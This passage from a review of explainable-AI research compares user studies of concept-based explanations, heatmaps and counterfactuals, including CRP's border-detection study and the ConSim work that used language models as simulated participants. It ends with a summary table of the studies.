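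For a photograph of a Northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly marked the head. CRP separated a red-spot concept from a black-eye concept on the head, and showed that dotted plumage on the body mattered most. It can also show that a concept present in the image counts against a label, as round buttons did for "laptop". But an inactive channel receives no credit because it contributes nothing to the next layer, so CRP usually can't show the effect of an absent concept.

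In the user study, 125 people judged whether a thick black border affected a classifier's predictions. The developers had trained one classifier to use the border and another that didn't. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different type of explanation. These are the results for three of them:

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
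| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw CRP explanations did significantly better than those who saw any of the four heatmap methods, including SHAP. Those who saw Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, yet they were the most confident, at 77%, compared with 76% for CRP. They also rated its heatmaps among the clearest, while CRP received the lowest clarity ratings. Choosing a method by surveying people's preferences could therefore have led to the wrong choice.

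An ordinary heatmap could mark the border, so the result doesn't depend on CRP expressing something outside the input. Showing people what a marked region meant seems to have helped. But unlike the engineer with the X-ray model, the participants knew which flaw to look for, so the study shows only that CRP can help confirm a suspicion.

### A simple baseline that beat concepts

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, found less benefit from concepts. They generated artificial images to control which attributes a model relied on, and asked 240 people to identify those attributes. In the baseline, people only compared various inputs and the model's predictions for them.

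People did better with this baseline than with concept-based explanations. They did about as well overall with counterfactual explanations as with the baseline, and the counterfactual explanations helped them identify some attributes more accurately.

The finding by Sixt and colleagues doesn't contradict the result for wolves, because both the task and the method of finding concepts were different. The method can make a large difference, since ACE and CRAFT were over 20 points apart on wolves. Still, the finding makes it important to compare any new explanation with plain examples. In the scene-recognition study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, concepts were only slightly better than examples, and most people wanted no more than 32 concepts.

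### Right predictions from a wrong explanation

Good performance on these tasks doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a wolf classifier relies on snow, but an explanation wrongly names pine trees. If most snowy photographs also contain pines, someone who looks for pines will predict the classifier's output well. Only photographs with just one of the two would reveal the mistake, and a test may contain few of these.

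Editing the pines out of a photograph would be a better check. Counterfactual simulation includes such edits, but it can reveal a wrong explanation only if they separate the real cause from the stated one. CRP's study instead relied on the researchers knowing which classifier used the border. The correct answers therefore show that the explanations carried information about that dependence, but not that the other concepts in them were accurate.

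CRAFT helped people predict the wolf classifier's outputs, but in Kumar and Ahuja's reconstruction test, its probability error was no lower than that of random numbers. The two studies used different networks, so CRAFT's explanations of the wolf classifier could still be accurate.

A poor usefulness score is as hard to interpret as a good one. In Hase and Bansal's study, students couldn't look back at the 16 examples while making predictions, and some had trouble remembering what they had learned. An accurate explanation could fail such a test because it was too long or too hard to apply to new cases.

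### Language models in place of participants

Testing one heatmap method on one task cost Colin and colleagues about $50, so comparing dozens of methods across many models would be expensive. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models as participants instead of people, and ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

GPT-4o-mini received a description of a text-classification task and a list of the concepts that mattered for each label, with each concept described by five words that strongly activated it. In some versions, GPT-4o-mini also received example texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts.

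The best concepts came from non-negative matrix factorization, which CRAFT also uses. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis came next. Two other methods did worse than giving no explanation. Two versions of Google's Gemini produced similar rankings, but this shows only that the rankings are consistent between language models. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that people would rank the methods the same way.

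The main risk is that a language model will solve the classification task itself and ignore the explanation. Explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when it saw the real label names. They helped when the researchers replaced a label such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", so that GPT-4o-mini had to work out what the label meant.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined both problems. It extended the test to word scores from LIME and to written explanations, and used four newer language models as participants. Three of the four did slightly better with explanations, most clearly with concept-based ones, while Llama-3.1-8B did worse with explanations.

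Even without examples or explanations, the language models often matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs. The researchers had chosen texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so perfect answers would have matched only 50%. To reach 70%, a language model must have repeated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. It can therefore seem to understand the classifier when it has only misread the same texts.

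The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference to accuracy. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another used "scholarship" and "professor" to describe a concept that counted against the label. Both methods had an average accuracy of 71.2%.

Hiding the label names created a different problem, because an explanation could then score well just by revealing what the labels meant. The researchers added a dummy explanation that used the label as its own concept, so it explained "Class_0" with the word "surgeon". It scored higher than every real concept method, despite containing no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including such a dummy in future tests and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

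This is the only study in this section that puts word scores, concepts and written explanations through the same prediction test. It can't show which is best for people, because no people took part. It also provides little evidence on whether models can explain themselves, since a separate language model, Qwen3.5-2B, wrote the explanations for the classifiers' predictions.

### The studies compared

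| Study | Comparison | Outcome measured | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | LIME and four other explanations, before and after | Predicting outputs | 32 | LIME: +11.3 points on income records, +1.0 on film reviews |
| Colin and colleagues | Six heatmap methods and no explanation | Predicting outputs | 1,150 | Gains on wolves and leaves, none on foxes |
| Fel and colleagues | CRAFT and heatmaps | Predicting outputs | – | Large gain on wolves, about one point on leaves, worse than no explanation on foxes |
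| CRP's user study | CRP and four heatmap methods | Detecting reliance on a border | 125 | CRP most accurate but rated least clear |
| Sixt and colleagues | Concepts, counterfactuals and a simple baseline | Identifying relevant attributes | 240 | Baseline beat concepts and roughly equalled counterfactuals |
| Sun | Evidence and written explanations | Perceived reliability | – | People generally considered evidence most reliable |
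| Poché and colleagues (2025) | Six sets of concepts and no explanation | Predicting outputs | Three language models, no people | Clear gains only with hidden label names |
| Poché and colleagues (2026) | Concepts, word scores and written explanations | Predicting outputs | Four language models, no people | Small gains with three of the four models |
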